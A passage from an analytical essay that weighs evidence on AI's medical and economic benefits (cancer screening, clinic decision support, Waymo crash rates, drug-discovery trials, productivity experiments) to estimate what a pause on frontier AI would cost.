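The favourable estimate is about sixty times the cautious one, although both start from the same trial. Even the cautious one may be too high as an annual figure, because MASAI measured a single round of screening. Cancers that radiologists find early in one round won't be there to find in the next, so the extra detection will probably shrink.

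Five-year survival rates would give a much larger but inflated estimate of lives saved. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, notes that almost all women with localised breast cancer survive five years, compared with about 33 percent of those whose cancer has spread to other organs. She suggests that catching many cancers early would already take medicine much of the way to a cure. Multiplying the 2,800 extra cancers by the 67-point difference would give about 1,900 lives a year, but most of those cancers would not have spread before the next screening. Earlier diagnosis also lengthens survival after diagnosis, even if the patient lives no longer. A woman who dies at 70 after a diagnosis at 66 has survived four years. If doctors had found the same cancer at 64 and she had still died at 70, she would count as a five-year survivor.

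Saving even 45 lives a year would be well worthwhile, whatever value of a statistical life (the sum people would pay to prevent one expected death) a government uses. This benefit comes from narrow AI, so a pause limited to frontier models would not put it at risk.

### Language models in clinics

General models could in principle help with far more diseases. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States, but nobody knows how many of these errors AI would prevent.

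Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model in ordinary patient visits. Its clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, treat conditions ranging from fevers to high blood pressure. A tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks their notes as they type and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Doctors who reviewed the records counted 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool. This is evidence of better decisions, though it comes partly from Penda, where Korom works.

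Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly gave 52 clinical officers the tool and left 51 without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of the 4,654 in the other group (2.0 percent). Some clinics supplied far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23 percent, with a confidence interval from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

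Even a small benefit would be cheap. The researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, or one for every 200, and at 4 cents a patient the model would prevent each failure for $8 of computing. Detecting modest effects on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician called Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a child's heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. Her story is compatible with the trial's result, because early treatment of a heart defect may change a child's life without affecting the next 14 days. But one success cannot show how often the tool helps or misleads clinicians.

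The better notes in Penda's clinics may also overstate the improvement in care. Expert reviewers in the randomised trial more often rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI as appropriate, but a study in two Nigerian clinics suggests caution about such ratings. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, asked 21 health workers to write a care plan for each patient and revise it after reading a language model's feedback. A doctor then examined the same patient and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of the patients and said the advice was helpful. Academic doctors who read only the notes, and so could not notice unrecorded symptoms, preferred the revised plans. The doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory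 tests showed no significant rise in the detection of malaria, anaemia or urinary infections.

Both trials tested models that developers have since surpassed, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better. Whether patients would benefit depends partly on what clinicians do with the advice. When experts in Kenya examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts, they rated 92 percent of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians had followed it fully in only 20 percent of cases. In Nigeria, health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones. A better model alone would not solve either problem, so faster progress may help such clinics less than the models' test scores suggest.

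### Whether doctors lose skill

AI can also leave doctors worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after.

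If reliance on AI caused the decline, it could affect the results of other trials too. In the months after the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI and 22.4 percent of those without. A trial covering only those months might show a gain of 2.9 percentage points from AI, although the same centres had done better before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could explain part of the benefit in earlier colonoscopy trials.

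But Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, did not fall.

A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. For experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent with AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, but afterwards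 it was not significantly different from what it had been before. The confidence interval for the experienced group is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. The study is small and its doctors used different software, but it is better evidence than the Polish study because the comparison was planned in advance.

Bad advice from AI is a more immediate danger. Sánchez cites experiments in which doctors read images much less accurately when the AI was wrong, and a trial in which wrong answers misled even doctors trained to use AI. A fair estimate of the benefit has to measure how doctors perform with the software, including when it makes mistakes.

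### Self-driving cars

In medicine, it is hard to compare the cancers AI helps find with the skills doctors lose by relying on it. With self-driving cars, the benefit and the harm are both counted in crashes, so one can subtract the crashes the cars cause from those they prevent.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the most detailed figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were involved in about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95 percent fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had. Waymo counts every such crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault.

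The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. Waymo's researchers leave out motorways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. The researchers assume that police reports miss 32 percent of human injury crashes, and they raise the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower.

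Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. The benchmark for human drivers does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night, and neither the benchmark nor Waymo's data includes much driving in snow. The size of the reduction also depends heavily on local human drivers. Waymo's injury rate is similar in Los Angeles (0.86) and San Francisco (0.67), but the benchmarks are 2.49 and 6.71, so the reductions are 65 and 90 percent respectively.

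The human drivers in the benchmark include drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. That makes it the right comparison for a city that wants to know what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but it overstates Waymo's advantage over a sober, careful driver. A crash rate for sober drivers alone is hard to calculate because nobody has good figures on how many miles they drive. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than newer human-driven cars, so vehicle age probably explains little of the gap.

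Critics can make mistakes with benchmarks too. Dividing all police-reported crashes in the United States by all miles driven gives 1.9 crashes per million miles. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the average vehicle is in 3.3 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles, so comparing it with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make the company look far worse than it is.

Waymo does not yet publish a separate figure for deaths. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers might have been involved in about three over the distance Waymo has covered. With so few deaths expected, even a perfect record would be weak evidence. Waymo has also had little effect on road safety nationally. When its cars were driving 4 million miles a week, the company estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about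 45 a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, more than ten thousand times the total distance Waymo's cars have driven without a driver.

Long before these data existed, RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths in any of the scenarios Kalra and Groves modeled, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* estimates that earlier release would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

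A simplified example shows how such numbers arise. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, and self-driving cars could take over a quarter of the driving. Cars that are 10 percent safer would then prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and cars that are 90 percent safer would prevent 9,000. If a country waits ten years for the second kind, 10,000 people die whom the first kind would have saved. If early release would have let developers learn enough on the road to build the second kind in five years, the loss is 5 × 1,000 + 5 × 9,000 = 50,000 lives. Kalra and Groves considered such learning important. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their warning that large improvements "may be difficult prior to deployment."

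Their reasoning suits cars, whose early failures are limited and correctable, better than it suits superintelligence.

The road data since 2017 weaken the case for releasing cars that are barely better than people. Waymo has reached the range that Kalra and Groves treated as nearly perfect, at least for injuries on city streets in mild weather, while doing a tiny share of the nation's driving. It needed public roads to get there, so the data do not show that developers could have done all their learning beforehand. The data also strengthen the case against holding back cars that have already proved safe. On the roads where Waymo has tested its cars, delay now means giving up an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes per mile, whereas RAND's calculation assumed an initial gain of only 10 percent.

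## Estimating how far more capable AI would speed up cures

The cures that AI companies promise would come from systems nobody has built yet, so an estimate of their value has to start from what holds medical research back today. A city deciding whether to allow Waymo's cars, which already exist, can instead use crash records to estimate what it would lose by keeping them off the road. Much more capable AI could bring cures years sooner if researchers mostly lack good ideas. It would help less if they mostly wait for cells to grow, patients to enrol and someone to provide funding, and fewer people would then die because of a slowdown in AI.

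### Amodei's case for a compressed century

The most detailed argument for a large speed-up is in *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before he ran Anthropic. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for weeks and directs laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and his forecast covers the years after it arrives.

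He borrows a method from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and extra intelligence likewise adds little where something else limits progress. He lists five such limits: cells, animals and machines work at their own speed; some data do not exist; some systems are too complex to predict; laws and ethics restrict what researchers may do; and nobody can break the laws of physics. He grants that a cancer cure may take some minimum time however clever the researchers are.

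Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over the years. It might invent a test on cells that replaces a slow experiment on animals, or design an instrument that collects the missing data. Biologists often object that AI can analyse their data but cannot improve it. Amodei replies that they are thinking of software for analysing data, whereas he means a virtual biologist that chooses the experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants and invents new methods.

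His figure of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years comes from an estimate of how quickly AI could make major discoveries. He thinks somebody makes one about once a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. His main example is CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He gives several reasons to think that talent limits the number of such discoveries. The same few researchers often make more than one. Many of the discoveries could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once. He guesses that AI could make them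 at least ten times as fast, but doubts it could make them a hundred times as fast, because some experiments must be done in sequence and each takes time.

The guess depends heavily on how faster discoveries affect the rest of biology. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times faster, while the other half continues at its old speed. If the two halves add up, ten years bring 10 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5) = 55 years of progress. But if every advance needs both a discovery and an equal amount of slow laboratory work, each year's worth of progress takes 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 years, and ten years bring only about 18. Amodei applies the tenfold increase to medicine as a whole because he believes that everything else mostly follows from the discoveries.

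Amodei also argues that more effective drugs would get through clinical trials faster. Regulators and paperwork cause some of the delay, but much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work, as most new ones do. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need a huge trial to detect so small a gain. If a drug works twice as well, they need only about a quarter as many patients. Regulators also move faster when the benefit is obvious, as with the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which they approved in nine months. BioSpace's *RevMed receives early FDA approval for ‘groundbreaking’ pancreatic cancer drug* reports a more recent example. Amodei therefore allows about a year for a very good drug to get through trials and approval.

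For cancer, he thinks reductions of 95 percent or more in both deaths and new cases are possible. He points out that death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades. But at that pace the rate falls by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, so a 95 percent reduction in deaths would require almost 150 years of progress. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which no laboratory discovery will speed up.

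Amodei has since brought the date closer. His 2024 essay counted five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, but in September 2026 he counted them from the present. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November, when Anthropic was selling shares to the public, he told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. The essay was more cautious, allowing that some rare cancers might persist and that doctors might be unable to reverse the damage in people who already have Alzheimer's. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, answered that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible.

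### Javorsky's reply

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky (2026) argues that cancer treatment is not held back by a shortage of intelligence. She cites estimates that the time medical knowledge takes to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, yet she writes that drug approvals have stayed flat for decades. On her account, the world already has more brilliant scientists than it can supply with laboratories, so Amodei's "country of geniuses" would also have to wait for equipment.

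The doubling figure is weak evidence, because more publications don't necessarily mean better thinking. Amodei says cancer death rates have fallen steadily, while Javorsky describes mortality as largely flat. Each is partly right about the United States. Cancer still kills about 600,000 people a year there, but the population has grown and aged, and the age-adjusted death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991. Progress has also been very uneven. The five-year survival rate for cancer of the oesophagus was 20 percent in 2011, when Javorsky's father was diagnosed with it, and 21.9 percent fourteen years later.

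The variety of tumours is one of her main reasons for doubt. In 2000, biologists listed six "hallmarks", or traits that cancers share, and by 2022 the list had grown to at least 14. Even cells within a single tumour can differ in what has gone wrong. *Cancer has a surprising amount of detail* describes the drug trastuzumab, which lets many women with breast cancer live far longer if their tumours make too much of a protein called HER2, but is useless otherwise. A cure for cancer may therefore mean hundreds of treatments, each for a small group. Amodei would answer that millions of AI biologists could work on hundreds of treatments at once, and he expects AI to make it affordable to fit a treatment to the genes of each tumour. That would take care of designing the treatments, but doctors would still have to find enough patients with each rare type of tumour to test them.

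Javorsky's next objection is that biologists have measured the human body badly. They have to rely on measurement because they have no complete rules for the body, whereas a computer can work out the consequences of a chess move from the rules alone. American hospitals designed their electronic records around billing. Up to 70 percent of biomedical findings fail to replicate, and 97 percent of treatments that cure mice fail in people. An AI trained on this literature would learn its mistakes too.

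Amodei's virtual biologist is meant to solve this problem by running better experiments. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to his essay, accepts the goal of compressing 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, but argues that researchers will need much faster experiments and better data to reach it. Javorsky wants many of the same improvements, including a national store of cancer data and laboratory models grown from human tissue. The dispute is over whether AI will bring about these improvements or people must fund them first. In either case, laboratories can start on them now, and a pause on frontier models would not prevent that work.

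Javorsky has a good answer to the example of the COVID vaccine trials. Researchers could see within weeks whether a vaccinated person fell ill, whereas a chronic disease can take decades to develop. "You cannot speed up a pregnancy with more engineers," she writes. A trial of a very effective drug needs fewer patients, but doctors who want to know whether it keeps a tumour from returning for five years still have to wait five years. According to Constantin, Anthropic's founders told investors that its models can cut the time it takes to write a trial report from months to minutes. This is a real saving, but it doesn't shorten the time doctors must follow patients before the report can be written.

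Both of them hope for the same shortcut, a blood test or other early sign that reliably predicts how a patient will fare years later. Javorsky calls finding one the most valuable technical problem in medicine. AI could help find candidates, and samples stored from old trials could help confirm them. But for a completely new kind of drug, doctors would still have to follow at least some patients for years to see how they fared before they could trust the sign.

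Her last objection is that a cure has to make money. Researchers used AI to discover an antibiotic, halicin, and confirmed in 2020 that it worked, but patients still cannot get it because antibiotics earn companies too little. Amodei thinks medicine has an unusually good record of getting new drugs into use once they exist. However, according to sources that Demsas lists beside a debate on AI and cancer, about two-thirds of hepatitis C patients do not get proper treatment, even though the best drugs cure about 95 percent of the patients who take them.

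Javorsky concludes that better-funded existing tools would save more lives than superintelligence. She would fund AI that designs drugs, predicts which compounds are toxic and detects cancer early. She would also fund work on CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram immune cells to attack a cancer, to cut its price from about $500,000 to between $10,000 and $20,000. She compares the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with a projected $540 billion of private spending on superintelligence in 2026.

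The $540 billion will pay for data centres that do many things besides medicine, and the gap is not a measure of what an extra dollar would achieve in either place. Investors who could no longer build data centres might put their money into property or shops instead of cancer research. Javorsky argues that the AI boom has drawn venture capital away from biotechnology, and if she is right, some of it might return. But Congress could double the cancer institute's budget without slowing AI. Her proposals are a good case for spending more on cancer. They support a pause only if more capable AI would add little to the same work, and she has identified obstacles it would face without estimating how much it could contribute despite them.

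### Whether AI can check its answers

In June 2026, the magazine The Argument published a debate about AI and cancer between two of its writers, Jerusalem Demsas and Kelsey Piper. Piper takes the danger of extinction more seriously than Demsas does and expects AI to transform the world, but she doubts that it will do much for cancer research. Demsas is cautiously optimistic about cancer. She argues that AI is very good at matching patterns, which is a large part of diagnosing and treating the disease. Piper's main argument is that language models do well on tasks with verifiable answers, and that many of the tasks involved in curing cancer don't have them.

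Verification matters because developers train these models by letting them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that pass a check. When the check is fast and reliable, a model can learn from millions of attempts. Mathematics offers the clearest evidence of how quickly models can improve this way. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. By late 2026, AI systems were proving famous conjectures that had been open for decades, and proof-checking software could confirm many of the proofs line by line.

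According to the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky accepts that more capable models bring faster progress in mathematics and physics, where the rules are known. In cancer research, some checks are quick and others are very slow. The table's waiting times for experiments are based on Amodei's essay, and its other waiting times are typical values.

| Question | How researchers answer it | Usual wait |
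|---|---|---|
| Is this proof correct? | Proof-checking software | Seconds to hours |
| Does this program read gene data correctly? | Tests on data with known answers | Minutes |
| Does this compound kill tumour cells in a dish? | Laboratory experiment | Days to weeks |
| Does it shrink tumours in mice? | Animal experiment | Months |
| Do patients live longer? | Clinical trial | Years |

Ten successive trials in patients take decades, compared with a few days at most for ten successive attempts at a proof. Amodei would answer that better judgement reduces the number of attempts, and that an AI can test a thousand compounds in dishes at once. Piper could reply that nobody yet knows how to train such judgement, since treatments that work in a dish or a mouse so often fail in people. Her objection would be much weaker if AI learned to predict from cells what would happen in patients, because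 a check that now takes years would then take weeks.

Mion (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that Anthropic's model Claude recently found a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. If it works, it belongs to the same class as CRISPR. One possible discovery cannot confirm Amodei's forecast of a tenfold increase in discoveries, but biologists can test the forecast by counting major new tools. If Amodei is right, they should soon see about ten a year instead of one.

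Demsas also points out that AI leaders mean different things when they talk about AI curing cancer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind means tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and helps chemists design drugs. Amodei, in her account, is relying on models that build better models until one can solve almost any problem. A pause on frontier models would delay Amodei's approach but allow most of Hassabis's to continue.

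### AI-designed drugs in trials

Drug developers have used AI for more than a decade, and their results are the closest thing to a test of these arguments. As of November 2026, regulators in the United States had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a few dozen people, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Several AI candidates have advanced far through this process.

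| Drug | Condition | Part played by AI | Stage | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Machine learning and physics simulations helped choose the molecule | Under review by the US regulator | Decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Scarring of the lungs | AI found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 | October 2029 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | AI improved an antibody | Phase 3 | Late 2028 or early 2029 |

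Rentosertib is the most informative of them. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. *AI Meets IPF*, the company's account, calls it the first drug of this kind to show promising results in a phase 2a trial. The trial gave 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air patients could force out of their lungs rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. That is encouraging in a disease that normally only gets worse, but only about 18 patients took the highest dose, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

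Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the phase 3 trial in July, and the first patient received the drug in September. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year, and the investigators expect the main results three years after the start. Better software for designing molecules could not shorten the year of treatment, but AI might shorten the rest of the trial, for example by helping doctors find suitable patients faster.

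Zasocitinib may become the first approved drug that could be called an AI drug. In two large trials, about 70 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. But the research chief of Nimbus, the company that discovered it, told a trade magazine that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The compound dates from 2020, and the protein it blocks was already a known target. Approval would show that computers can help chemists find a very good molecule, but it would be weak evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease.

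An ALS drug that Verge Genomics identified with AI also failed, never getting past an early trial, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Bilodeau adds that AI drugs have succeeded more often than others in phase 1, but that this advantage may not last into later phases. By the US regulator's rough figures, 70 percent of all drugs pass phase 1, 33 percent of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass phase 3, so about 6 in 100 get through all three. If AI raised the phase 1 success rate to 90 percent and changed nothing else, about 8 in 100 would get through. If it instead doubled the phase 2 success rate, about 13 would. Most drugs fail in phase 2 because they do not help patients enough, so phase 2 results will be much better evidence of AI's value than phase 1 results have been.

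Javorsky counts 13 years of AI drug companies, along with IBM's Watson, among the technology industry's broken promises in medicine. Amodei could fairly object that a drug in phase 3 today began with software from several years ago. By the same reasoning, the first large trials of drugs that today's models helped to invent will mostly produce results in the 2030s, and governments will have to decide on the pace of AI before then.

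### What a year's delay would cost

A government considering a pause needs to estimate how many deaths the pause would cause by delaying cures, and it can do this step by step. Cancer kills about 9.8 million people a year. The other inputs in this table are invented to show the method.

| Step | Input | Deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths in a year | 9.8 million | 9,800,000 |
| Share that the delayed treatments could avert | 30% | 2,940,000 |
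| Lag in treatment for each year of AI delay | 3 months | 735,000 |
| Share of these patients whom treatment would reach | 50% | 367,500 |

With these inputs, delaying AI by one year would cause about 370,000 deaths, not 9.8 million. The 30 percent must exclude deaths that ordinary research and existing AI would prevent by the same date, because the delay does not cause them.

A delay causes a one-time loss, even if the treatments come into use gradually. Suppose they would save half a million people in 2035 and a million in every later year, and a delay moves the whole schedule back by a year. Half a million more people die in 2035 and another half million in 2036, but from 2037 the two schedules match. The total is one million deaths, which is the number of lives eventually saved each year multiplied by the length of the delay in years.

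The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling any one doubles the result. The input people are most uncertain about therefore matters most. The next table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Low and high values | Deaths per year of AI delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths in a year | 9.5 to 10.5 million | 360,000 to 390,000 |
| Share avertible | 5% to 80% | 60,000 to 980,000 |
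| Lag in treatment | half a month to 12 months | 60,000 to 1,470,000 |
| Share reached | 20% to 90% | 150,000 to 660,000 |

The lag has the widest range, a factor of 24, and is the easiest input to get wrong. Slow trials alone don't shorten it. If a drug needs five years of trials and AI discovers it in 2031 instead of 2030, patients get it a full year later, in 2036 instead of 2035. The lag shrinks only if the drug would have had to wait for other work anyway and that work continues during the pause. For example, if AI needs a large data set that biologists would not finish until 2031, and they keep collecting during the pause, patients may lose nothing.

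Javorsky's obstacles therefore affect the estimate in different ways. People can work on missing data and crowded laboratories during a pause in AI development, which can shorten the lag. Bad incentives reduce the share of patients whom treatment reaches. The time a disease takes to develop postpones the benefit but leaves the harm from each year's delay about the same. Critics are therefore often mistaken when they cite slow trials as a reason that a pause would do little harm.

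Amodei's views imply that each year of delay leads to 8.4 million more deaths, given his 95 percent reduction in cancer deaths, a full year's lag and treatment for 90 percent of patients. A sceptic who takes the low value for these three inputs gets about 4,000. Both calculations use the same number of cancer deaths, so the two-thousandfold difference comes entirely from beliefs about AI and medicine. Anyone who quotes a result should say which lag they assumed and why.

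Cancer kills about 27,000 people a day, but a day's delay in AI would cause that many deaths only if AI could prevent every cancer death, each day of AI delay held treatment back by a full day, and every patient in the world received it. With the invented inputs, a day's delay causes about 1,000 deaths. This is still a terrible loss, and a pause would have to improve safety a great deal to justify it. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day includes every cause, from heart disease to road accidents, and each would need a separate estimate of this kind.

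Some opponents of a slowdown repeat Castro's mistake of citing the benefits of current AI as a reason not to limit future systems. Newton (2026), in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, supports the case against waiting by noting that AI is "already helping physicians treat patients", but slowing the development of frontier models would not stop this.

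## Counting gains and losses in professional work

Millions of people already use AI at work, and researchers have timed some of them, whereas nobody can yet observe the cures that advocates of speed promise. Mistakes tend to arise when people add up the results, because time saved on a task, a firm's output and a society's welfare are separate quantities, and people in public debates often treat a figure for one as if it measured another.

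### From a saved hour to a better-off society

An accountant works 40 hours a week and spends four of them, or 10 percent, answering routine emails. If AI cuts that time by 30 percent, she saves 1.2 hours a week, or 3 percent of her working time. Even software that answered every email instantly could save her only 10 percent.

Her firm can complete about 3 percent more work if she spends the 1.2 hours on tax returns, but no more than before if she has to wait for clients to send their receipts.

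Output can rise without improving welfare, meaning how well off people are. When lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit use AI to write longer briefs, both firms bill for more work, but the court still has one dispute to settle and more to read. Welfare can also rise when output doesn't, for example if the accountant finishes the same work sooner and goes home earlier on Fridays.

Adding together the value of time saved, lower costs and lower prices counts the same gain more than once. Suppose AI saves a company staff time worth $1 million, which cuts its costs by $1 million, and the company lowers its prices by the same amount. A report that added these figures would show $3 million of benefits, but the total gain is $1 million, which goes to customers through the lower prices.

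### Faster support agents

One of the best-known positive results comes from a large software company that gave its customer support agents an AI assistant, which suggested replies during chats. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. This comparison is weaker than random assignment but much better than asking people whether they feel more productive.

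Agents with access to the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work, while the best agents became only slightly faster and did slightly worse work. The likely reason is that the assistant had learned the best agents' habits and spread them to everyone else.

If agents resolve 15 percent more issues per hour, each issue takes 13 percent less time. But customers don't have more problems just because agents work faster, so a company could handle the same number of complaints with 870 agents instead of 1,000. The gain to society would then be whatever the other 130 people did next, which the study cannot show. Business Data Solutions (2026) quotes the economists acknowledging that they had no data on wages, overall demand for labour or the skills of the people the firm hired.

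Results can also differ between companies. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved the conversations but not the rate at which agents solved customers' problems, and that it disrupted the work of the best agents.

### Slower programmers, and then faster ones

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that AI made experienced programmers less productive, although almost everyone had expected a gain. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the programmers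 described the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look good by splitting the same work into smaller tasks.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers knew their code very well, worked on projects that averaged more than a million lines, and accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 percent. Many claims about AI at work come from surveys in which workers estimate their own time savings, and this experiment is a good reason to distrust those estimates. The Nigerian health workers who praised the advice they got from AI seem to have made a similar mistake.

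METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten programmers who had returned from the first experiment, and 4 percent less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people who gained most from AI were the least willing to take part. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had kept tasks out of the experiment that they did not want to do without it.

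An independent reanalysis supports the idea that the gains vary by task. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI saved programmers 6 percent of their time overall and 12 percent on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially.

The two experiments give a rough idea of what less than a year of progress was worth to these programmers. By METR's central estimates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with the tools of early 2025 and 82 with those of late 2025. If progress had stopped in between, the programmers would have lost 18 minutes per task rather than the full difference of 37, because they could have stopped using AI, though they might not have, since they believed it was helping them. Some of the improvement may come from practice, which a pause would not have prevented.

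By 2026 many programmers were handing whole assignments to AI agents and running several at once, so the time spent on a single task no longer measured the gain. The research group Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes made to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. It had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change unaided. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken the engineer more than 24 hours. People who build a coding agent are probably unusually good at using one, and large changes are not always valuable. Even so, the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to programming now. AI now does programmers' main work, the equivalent of the accountant's tax returns rather than the emails, so the 10 percent ceiling no longer applies.

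### Estimates for the whole economy

Economists can estimate AI's effect on a national economy with the same kind of multiplication. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of the work in the American economy. He expected companies to find AI profitable for only 23 percent of that work within ten years, and to save 27 percent of labour costs where they used it. Labour makes up about 53 percent of the costs of this work. Multiplying these shares (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53) gives a gain of about 0.66 percent over ten years in what the economy produces from the same labour and capital.

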